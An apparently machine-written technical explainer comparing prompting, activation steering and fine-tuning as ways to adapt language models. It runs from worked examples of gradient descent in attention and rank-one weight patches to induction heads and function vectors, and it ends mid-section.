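# In-context learning, activation steering and fine-tuning: three ways to adapt a language model, and how far they are equivalent

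## What a prompt, a steering vector and a weight update each change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It produces an answer by running repeatedly, adding one token each time. The answer depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and general training rarely sets them exactly as a particular user wants. For example, a bank may want the model to write formal English, and a game studio may want it to talk like a pirate.

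Users can adapt a trained model's behavior in several ways. They can put instructions or worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives. They can use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, as it runs. Or they can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, also sort the methods by whether they change the input, the activations or the weights. They argue that steering should count as a way of adapting models, alongside the other two, and not only as a tool for studying models.

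If a prompt, a steering vector and a weight update are different ways to achieve the same result, developers can choose between them on cost and convenience, and a safety test of a prompted model is also a test of the fine-tuned one. Neither conclusion follows if the results differ.

One example can illustrate all three methods. A customer asks a shop's assistant, "hey when do you open tmrw?" The unmodified model answers, "We open at 9, see you then!" The shop's owner would like it to answer, "The shop opens at nine o'clock tomorrow morning."

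### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar blocks. Take the question mark at the end of the customer's message. The model first converts it into a vector of, say, 4096 numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds something. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who worked it out on toy models of at most two layers without the MLP part described below. The additive structure itself is common to large transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one block as two additions:

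$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

(Both works leave out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each operation.)

Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. For our question mark at position $t$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token up to and including $t$, and turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

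$$A_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

If the key of "open" matches the query well, most of what this head adds to the question mark's stream comes from the word "open". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector $h'$ to a higher dimension, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original dimension. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

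The three methods change different parts of this computation. A prompt adds tokens before the question mark, so the sum over $j$ includes terms for their keys and values, but the weight matrices stay the same. Steering adds a vector to $h$ at some layer and leaves the tokens and matrices unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the matrices, so the same tokens produce different queries, keys, values and MLP outputs. All three can affect the next token only through the vector at the final position, which is one reason to suspect that they are more alike than they appear.

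### A formal answer from the prompt

In-context learning (ICL) changes a model's behavior through examples or information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Each worked example is a shot. A two-shot prompt for the shop might read "where's my parcel → Your parcel will arrive on Thursday; got this in blue? → We regret that this item is not available in blue; hey when do you open tmrw? →", and a capable model continues in the same formal register without being told to. Many authors, including Ostermann and colleagues, also count a plain instruction ("Answer formally") as ICL and call it the zero-shot case. They also note that rewording a prompt or reordering its examples can change the result, a familiar weakness of the method.

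During the run, the model stores the examples as keys and values, one set per token per layer. The memory these take up grows in direct proportion to the number of prompt tokens (Wu, 2025, *On representation steering*). If that store is cleared and a new conversation starts without the examples, the assistant goes back to replying "see you then!"

### A formal answer from a steering vector

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is difference-in-means. Run the model on many texts that show the trait and many that lack it, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract:

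$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{formal}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{informal}], \qquad h \leftarrow h + m \cdot v$$

If the two sets match in topic, length and vocabulary, the effects of these should largely cancel, leaving a direction that represents formality. The multiplier $m$ sets the strength, and a negative $m$ reverses the direction.

Variants differ in how they collect the examples and where they add the resulting vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and they add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *The Effectiveness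 of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate steering vector for each layer.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, built a vector for formality. Their data pairs formal sentences such as "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" with informal versions such as "Sounds like a rhetorical question :)". They wrote pairs of few-shot prompts with four examples each, using the same queries but formal answers in one prompt and informal answers in the other. They averaged the activations over 30 such pairs and took the difference between the two versions. Then they gave the model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, a query without examples and added this difference to the outputs of the attention heads rather than to the residual stream, using a separate vector for each token of the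 answer. The vector therefore captures the average effect of in-context examples on the activations and applies it without the examples. Function vectors, which sum the outputs of a few attention heads, use a similar idea.

During playback, even weak steering throughout the answer reduced fluency, whether toward formality or informality. The model was formal by default, so steering could add little formality. A multiplier of −1 on the formal vector made the answers less formal, as expected from the formula. Too large a multiplier is a general problem. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found across 50 behaviors that expression of the trait first rises with steering strength and then falls, while coherence only drops.

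A steering vector can also change properties other than the one it is named for. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered formality in nine languages with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separately adjustable features. About 90% of the outputs stayed in the language of the text. Most of the rest switched to English, and this happened more often when steering towards informality, presumably because the model's informal register is mostly English.

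Steering with a fixed vector also differs from prompting in how strongly it affects each token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering that the model performs by itself, and compares it with the usual steering methods. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while a fixed vector with a fixed multiplier changes them by the same amount at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore estimate a separate strength for each token from the activations, which brings steering closer to prompting but gives up the single constant multiplier.

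### A formal answer from new weights

For full fine-tuning, the shop collects a few hundred or a few thousand customer questions with formal answers. Training then adjusts all the weights, in many small steps, to make each token of those answers more probable given the text before it. If the original weights are $\Phi_0$, the fine-tuned weights are $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model has weights.

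That is expensive to compute and to store, and most of the experiments in this field use something lighter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation: freeze a weight matrix $W$ and learn only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices,

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For an input $x$ the layer now returns $Wx + BAx$ (in practice with a constant scaling on the second term). $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ turns these into a change of the output, which therefore depends on the input, unlike a fixed steering vector.

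*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains for a matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 values, or one for every 256 entries. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to only the query and value matrices and reduced the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W$, so that the model runs exactly as fast as the original, and subtract it again later. A LoRA update therefore changes the weights, but it is easier to undo than full fine-tuning if someone has kept $A$ and $B$.

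### Methods in between

Some methods fit none of these descriptions neatly. A soft prompt is a handful of vectors placed in the input where word tokens would go, but no word corresponds to them: training finds their values while the weights stay frozen. It acts like a prompt and comes about like fine-tuning. Representation fine-tuning, from the paper *ReFT* (2024), does for steering what soft prompts do for prompting. It learns an edit of the activations at chosen layers and chosen token positions, in its main version

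$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ picks out $r$ directions in the activation space, and $W$ and $b$, which here are small learned parameters and not the model's own, supply new values along those directions. Everything outside them stays untouched. The edit depends on $h$, so it can be large for one token and small for another. *ReFT* describes a simplified variant as LoRA applied directly to the activations, and adds that LoRA proper cannot act on the residual stream, since the stream has no weights to change.

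The sizes below are for a model of width 4096. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts a steering vector's size as its entries plus one number for the strength, and reports that rank 4 is often enough for ReFT. The soft prompt's length is arbitrary.

| Method | What it changes | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | input tokens | none beyond the text |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | input vectors | 81,920 |
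| Steering vector, one layer | activations | 4,097 |
| ReFT, rank 4, one layer | activations | 32,772 |
| LoRA, rank 8, one matrix | weights | 65,536 |
| Full fine-tuning, one matrix | weights | 16,777,216 |

A real model has dozens of layers with several matrices each, so the lower rows grow much further in practice.

### What "equivalent" could mean

Suppose the shop tries all three routes and gets the same polite sentence about nine o'clock from each. Agreement on one input is easy to achieve. Let $v$ be the vector at the final position after the last block when the prompt includes the examples, minus the corresponding vector when it doesn't. Adding $v$ at that point in the run without examples makes the next-token probabilities match exactly, because they depend only on the vector there. A suitable change of weights can do the same. But the next customer's question will in general need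 a different $v$, which this construction gives no way to predict.

Matching outputs cannot establish that the prompt, the vector and the new weights share a mechanism, meaning that they work through the same attention heads or the same directions in the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that even steering that works as intended may affect several features at once, or produce the behavior through a path that the unsteered model does not use. They give the example of a direction that controls refusal, which need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

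Two methods can also be equivalent in the sense that they produce the same behavior on new inputs, which is what users mostly care about. Panickssery and colleagues found a case where they did not. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The fine-tuned model did well on held-out questions in the same format, but the training did not carry over to open-ended questions, where a steering vector made from the same dataset did work. This was one behavior out of seven, in a small model from 2023 trained with a single pass over the data, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning in general. It does show that two methods using the same examples can produce different behavior when the format changes. This could happen even if the methods shared a mechanism, since both may push the model's activations in the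 same direction but respond to different cues.

Behavior on new inputs can be compared on generalization, robustness and persistence. Generalization is how far the installed behavior extends to inputs unlike those used to install it, such as whether the assistant stays formal when the customer asks for a poem or writes in Portuguese. Robustness is how well the behavior holds under pressure, such as when the customer rewords the question or writes "drop the stiff tone, mate". (Ostermann and colleagues use a related criterion, reliability, which also covers stability over repeated trials.) Persistence is how long the behavior lasts, both after the intervention ends and through later text and further training. The three routes differ in persistence by construction: examples act while they remain in the context, a vector acts while the software keeps adding it, and new weights act until someone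 changes them again. How strongly each still acts after a hundred further messages has to be measured experimentally.

Proofs and toy models mostly concern matching outputs, since researchers can use them to construct the weight change that reproduces a given prompt's effect. To look for a shared mechanism, researchers intervene on attention heads and analyze the internals of fine-tuned models. Evidence about behavior on new inputs comes from fitted models of behavior, experiments that give each method the same data, benchmarks, studies that use several methods to instill the same persona, and tests of how long the change lasts.

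## Proofs and toy models: is a prompt a hidden weight update?

If the shop's owner puts two formal answers in the prompt, the assistant's weights don't change, but researchers have argued since 2022 that the examples act like a weight update. Some mean that the model learns from the examples as it would in training, by running a form of gradient descent as it processes the prompt. Others mean only that some change to the weights would have produced the same output. The first claim is much bolder, and the two need different evidence.

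### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

Gradient descent is the procedure behind fine-tuning. It measures the model's error on the training examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the simplest case the model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $y$ as $wx$. Take two examples, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, which both fit $y=2x$, and measure the error as half the sum of the squared differences. One step of size $\eta$ from the starting weight $w_0$ gives

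$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \sum_i (w_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

With $w_0 = 0$ and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1. After this one step, the model predicts 3 for the query $x = 3$, which is half the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer can arrive at the same 3 with fixed weights. Leave out the softmax, so that a head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. Researchers call this simplified version linear attention. Let each example's key be $x_i$ and its value $\eta y_i$, and let the query $x_q$ be 3:

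$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \sum_i (\eta y_i)(x_i x_q) = w_1 x_q$$

The example $(1,2)$ contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the example $(2,4)$ contributes 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, for a total of 3. Both calculations use the same products in a different order. Gradient descent sums the examples into a weight and then applies it to the query, while attention applies each example to the query and then sums the results.

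*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves this for inputs and outputs of any dimension and for any starting weight. (The paper averages the error over the examples instead of summing it, so a step size of 0.1 would move the weight only to 0.5.) A second layer can take a second step, which in the example brings the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. After five layers the prediction is 5.8.

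Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples each, and drew new problems at every step so that the layer could not memorize the answers. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. Its weights also matched the hand-written ones after a simple rescaling, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights did just as well. When the inputs went beyond the training range, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. Because the weights and failures match as well as the predictions, this is strong evidence that the layer works by gradient descent.

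The match between in-context learning and gradient descent weakens as the model becomes more realistic. Trained models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer. The match was worse with softmax and layer normalization, which standard transformers use. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

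In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can carry out either gradient descent or ridge regression, a formula that finds the best weights while penalizing large ones. They then trained a larger toy model, a 16-layer transformer, on regression problems with eight input variables. Its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact best fit, and noticeably less well with one gradient step. For the two examples above, least squares gives 6 and one gradient step gives 3. Which algorithm best matched the model's predictions depended on the model's depth and the noise in the data.

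So even on linear regression, only some trained transformers do gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why the smallest ones do, by proving that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one step of it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the hypothesis to softmax attention and classification, using a kernel version of gradient descent that replaces the plain product of example and query with another measure of similarity.

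### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to ordinary language models, which nobody had trained on regression problems. They also dropped the softmax. The attention output for a query vector $q$ then splits into a part from the user's own text, whose token vectors form the matrix $X$, and a part from the tokens $x'_i$ of the examples:

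$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q$$

Each example token adds an outer product (a column vector times a row vector) to $\Delta W$. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds outer products, each of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, with the value vectors $W_V x'_i$ in place of the errors.

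The analogy has two gaps. First, a value vector need not contain an error, because nothing in the formula compares a prediction with a label. It contains one only if the matrices have suitable entries, as in von Oswald's construction. Second, the split depends on leaving out the softmax. Softmax makes all attention weights sum to one, so any example added to the prompt takes weight away from the user's text. In the regression example, softmax would turn the products 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. A head with the labels 2 and 4 as its values would output 3.9, and its output could not exceed 4 for any query.

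Dai and colleagues supported the analogy with experiments on GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text classification datasets. They either gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned its key and value matrices on the same examples in one pass, in the same order. On average, the prompted models correctly answered more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompted models were mostly far more accurate overall. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. With the prompt, it also got 91.8% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected, about what its overall accuracy would predict. If prompting were equivalent to fine-tuning on the same examples, the gap between 73.9% and 92.7% would also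 need explaining.

They also used cosine similarity to compare how the two methods changed each attention layer's output, relative to a run without examples. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each vector to length one before subtracting, so part of the original vector remains in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough, more than either average. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

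They then ran the same comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. The table gives their corrected scores for five of the datasets.

| Similarity of prompting and fine-tuning | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention output, random weights | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
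| Attention scores, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, random weights | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For the attention output, the random model does about as well as the trained one, so a similarity of this size isn't evidence of learning. The results for the attention scores (the dot products before the softmax) are less clear, with the trained model doing much better on SST5 and somewhat better on SST2 and Subj. Deutch and colleagues take the result as strong evidence against the hypothesis. It may be fairer to say that it removes most of the evidence for the hypothesis.

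A prompt's effect on the activations at layer 5 can also depend only on earlier layers, because the model runs its layers in order, whereas a gradient for layer 5 depends on later layers too, since it is computed from the error at the output. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of gradient descent that respects this order by training each layer only on a provisional prediction read from that layer. Over six datasets, this raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for the attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention scores. They still consider these similarities low, and could not rule out that side effects, such as the variant's larger updates, caused the rise.

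Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, used the order of the examples to argue against the equivalence. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same weights whatever the order, but a language model's answer depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, because each example's vectors depend only on that example and the text before it. Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters in training if the model is trained on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Order still seems to matter less in training than in the prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-topic dataset in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied significantly more when the examples were in the prompt than when they fine-tuned the model with order-sensitive methods.

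Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens. A prompted and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of these than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. This may mainly be a difference between prompting and bad fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples, and two models fine-tuned with different settings also mostly shared few top tokens. Accuracy on the news topics was 42% after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512.

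Another of their arguments, about sparsity, is weaker. In von Oswald's construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices are zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the product of the two matrices has to match, and two matrices with no zeros can have a product that is mostly zeros.

There is no good evidence that prompting a language model with examples is equivalent to fine-tuning it on them. The prompted model could still be running gradient descent on some small model encoded in its activations, as the regression transformers do. Shen and colleagues tested this narrower hypothesis by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and again found a gap between prompting and fine-tuning. But they were guessing where the small model might be, and could not search every subset of the weights.

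### A rank-one patch for any prompt

The shop's owner might write only "Answer formally", which gives gradient descent no examples to fit. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a result that covers every prompt, including this one. They asked which change to the weights would have had the same effect as the prompt, leaving aside what the model does with the text.

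Take one transformer block, and for the moment ignore the residual connection around the MLP. Let $A(x)$ be the attention layer's output for the last token of the query when the model sees the query alone, and $A(C,x)$ the output for the same token when the prompt $C$ comes first. The difference, $\delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$, is everything that the prompt contributes at this point. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. A patch $\Delta W$ can therefore replace the prompt if

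$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\,A(x) = W\,\delta A$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\delta A)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $A(x)$ verifies the formula, because $A(x)^\top A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $W\,\delta A$. This requires only that $A(x)$ is not zero. The patch is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. Of all the matrices that solve the equation, it also has the smallest sum of squared entries.

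Here is a case small enough to do by hand:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(C,x)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The prompt adds $\delta A = (0,1)$, and $W\,\delta A = (0,2)$. The patch is

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the prompt, the input is $(2,0)$, and the original matrix maps it to $(2,0)$. The patched matrix maps it to $(2,2)$, which is also what the original matrix produces from $(2,1)$, the input with the prompt. The rest of the MLP therefore computes the same result with the patch as with the prompt.

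A real block needs a second correction. The attention output also bypasses the MLP along the residual stream, where $\delta A$ would still be missing, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta A$ to the bias at the end of the block. They note that this part of the update resembles a steering vector. With this correction, the block's output exactly matches its output with the prompt, so the next block receives the right input and the same construction works for every block. They checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Over 100 test problems, the outputs of each block with the prompt and with the patches agreed to about $10^{-6}$, as expected from rounding.

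One follow-up brings the result closer to current models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it from the last token to any position in the text, and to blocks that normalize their inputs in the standard way. Each position gets its own rank-one patch. This paper, too, tests the result only on linear regression.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, tested this on language models. Gemma, a family of open models from Google, has no bias terms to absorb the missing $\delta A$, and its MLP starts with two weight matrices instead of one. Goldwaser and colleagues patched both matrices and put the rest into a vector that scales the MLP's output. They asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot,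 then removed the prompt and patched the weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the prompted model at every step. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in practice, it agreed on only 87.5% of tokens, because computing the new scaling vector can mean dividing by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored full agreement. The method also worked with an image in the prompt and on Falcon, a model with a different architecture.

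Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that patches exist for almost any common type of block, including mixture-of-experts blocks, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. The first part of the MLP must be able to compensate for a changed input, and the last part must be able to add any required vector to the output. A block that normalizes its output to a fixed length, with no trainable scale, would fail the second condition, but they know of no real model built that way.

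Replacing the prompt with a patch doesn't save any computation, because the model has to process the prompt to get the $A(C,x)$ needed to calculate the patch. In the Mars test, Goldwaser and colleagues ran the original model with its full context and computed a new set of weights for every token of the forecast.

### The next query needs another patch

They had to recompute the weights because the patch contains $A(x)$. Suppose that a second query in the small example has the attention output $A(x') = (0,2)$. The patch from the first query does nothing to it:

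$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the shop's assistant worked this way, the patch would make it formal about opening hours and leave it as chatty as before about parcels. The two vectors in the example are at right angles, the extreme case. In general, the patch gives a second query the first query's correction $W\,\delta A$ multiplied by

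$$\frac{A(x)\cdot A(x')}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

so a similar query gets nearly the full correction and an opposite one gets it with the sign reversed. That may be quite different from the effect the prompt would have had.

Another rank-one patch, with second row $(1,1)$ and zeros above it, also maps $(2,0)$ to the required $(0,2)$. Unlike the smallest patch, it maps $(0,2)$ to $(0,2)$ as well. If the prompt adds $(0,1)$ to the attention output for every query, this patch is right for both queries. An exact match on one query therefore does not determine how the change generalizes.

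Even the better patch fails on a third query, with $A(x'')=(2,2)$. This vector is the sum of the other two, so any matrix that adds $(0,2)$ for each of them must add $(0,4)$ here, but the prompt still adds only $(0,2)$. No single change to $W$ can therefore reproduce the prompt's effect on all three queries. Adding a fixed vector after $W$ can, but only because the example assumes that the prompt always has the same effect. In a real model, the effect varies because attention picks out different parts of the prompt for different queries.

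Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2024, for transformers with linear attention, that the standard attention weights cannot absorb a prompt exactly. Dherin and colleagues settle for an approximation that they call a thought patch. They collect $K$ queries, work out the correction each one needs, and choose the single matrix $\Delta$ that comes closest to all of them:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \Delta\,A(x_k) - W\,\delta A_k \rVert^2$$

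For the three queries above, the answer is a matrix with second row $(\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{2}{3})$. It adds 1.33 for the first two queries and 2.67 for the third, but the correct amount is 2 for all three. Every query gets some correction, but each correction is off by 0.67.

Dherin and colleagues fitted thought patches to between 1 and 100 queries and tested them on 100 new ones. Patches fitted to few queries did well on those queries but poorly on the new ones. As the number grew, the errors on fitted and new queries converged, and the patched model's output approached that of the model with its prompt. This was an easy setting, because the model had a single layer and each prompt described a linear function of two variables, so a patch only had to capture two slopes. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, Mazzawi and colleagues have since used the same approach to absorb complex prompts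 in language models and generate whole texts without those prompts. Doc-to-LoRA, which produces a LoRA update from a document, has a similar aim.

Fine-tuning also has to use one change of weights for all queries. The problem with the third query does not apply to it directly, because training can adjust the attention layers and every other matrix along with $W$, and the result does not have to match the prompt exactly. But the problem is a concrete reason to expect a fine-tuned model and a prompted one to differ on some queries even when they agree on the training examples.

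### Does the patch amount to learning?

Dherin and colleagues connect their theorem to the older hypothesis. Feed the prompt to the model one token at a time and compute the patch after each token. The patched matrix then moves from $W_0$ to $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on, and each move has the form of a gradient step,

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta_i^\top W)$$

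where $h = 1/\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$ is the step size and $\Delta_i$ depends on how much the next token changes the attention output. This looks like a proof that every transformer learns from its prompt by gradient descent, with no need for linear attention or regression problems.

Any series of additions to a weight can be written as gradient steps, so writing a prompt's effect this way doesn't show that the prompt trains the model in the ordinary sense. Suppose a weight moves from 0 to 5 and then to −3. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-5w$ and the second is a gradient step on the loss $8w$. Each loss is derived from the move it is supposed to explain. Neither has a minimum for the weight to approach, and the next token brings a new loss. Ordinary training fixes the loss in advance, so we can check whether the steps reduce it.

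Dherin and colleagues concede the point in a remark. They say that what matters is the content of $\Delta_i$, which measures the effect of one more token and is zero if the token has none. They also show that with linear attention and suitable weights, the steps become real gradient descent on the squared error, which is the calculation that took $w$ from 0 to 1.

Their best evidence is an experiment on a one-layer transformer trained on regression problems. They computed its implicit update as it read more examples, and separately fine-tuned the MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time. Test error fell in a similar way for both, and the two kinds of update pointed in closely similar directions. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, so the result counts in favor of the hypothesis. But von Oswald and colleagues had already found gradient descent in this kind of model, and the language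 models tested by Shen and by Deutch behaved differently.

The theorem also cannot show that a model is learning, because it holds even for a transformer with random weights, which learns nothing from its examples. It holds too when a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time, replaces the attention layer. Dherin and colleagues found that the successive updates never settled down in this case, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. They suggest that this is why recurrent networks are poor at in-context learning. If so, in-context learning depends on how the updates behave, since both kinds of model have them.

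The patch also doesn't show where in the model the prompt takes effect. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes give the same output. They spread theirs over all the layers, partly to keep each change small, but in theory changing only the final layer would be enough. Someone who looked only at the patches could conclude that the task is located in every layer or only in the last one, depending on which method produced them.

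Earlier researchers found that rank-one changes to an MLP matrix can overwrite single facts in a language model, and the implicit update is also rank-one. Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits, like steering vectors, act on the mechanism the model uses to adapt to a prompt. That could be true, but the theorem would give a rank-one patch whatever the mechanism was, because it only has to correct one vector at a time. Goldwaser and colleagues state that being able to compress a prompt into weights does not imply that the transformer runs an algorithm that does this.

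The theorem shows that a small weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect on any one next token. The change has rank one per matrix, well below the rank 8 of a typical LoRA. But it would match the model's output equally well whether the model had copied a phrase from an example, recognized a task familiar from its training or worked out a new rule. To tell these apart, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation, for instance by taking function vectors from a prompt with examples and inserting them into a run without examples.

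## Interventions on attention heads: how examples become a task vector

The shop's assistant was trained on plenty of formal English, so the two formal answers in its prompt may only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use. Several research groups have argued that a model compresses the examples into a single vector that represents the task, and that later layers apply this vector to the query. Unlike an implicit weight update, which researchers calculate but the model never makes, a task vector should exist inside the model. Researchers can look for it by changing part of the computation during a run and measuring how the answer changes.

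### Induction heads copy from earlier in the text

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. After "Ms Okafor called. Ms", it raises the probability of "Okafor". In the prompt "what a joy → positive; I fell asleep → negative; great cast →", the last arrow matches the two earlier ones, so the head attends to "positive" and "negative". By itself, this makes both labels more likely without favoring either.

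Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) traces the initial evidence to small models with one to three attention layers and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared during training at the same time as these models became better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing the heads reduced that advantage.

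To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the repeat, they measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed it the first time. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so a high score reflects only matching and copying.

Copying cannot explain every answer, however. In "hot → cold, up → down, fast →", the correct answer "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt.

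### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task itself. Take the antonym task. They collected many prompts like the one above, with different examples and queries, and kept those that the model answered correctly. For each attention head $j$, they averaged its output at the last token over this set of prompts $P$:

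$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_j(p)$$

The right answer differs from prompt to prompt, so the average should keep mainly what the prompts have in common.

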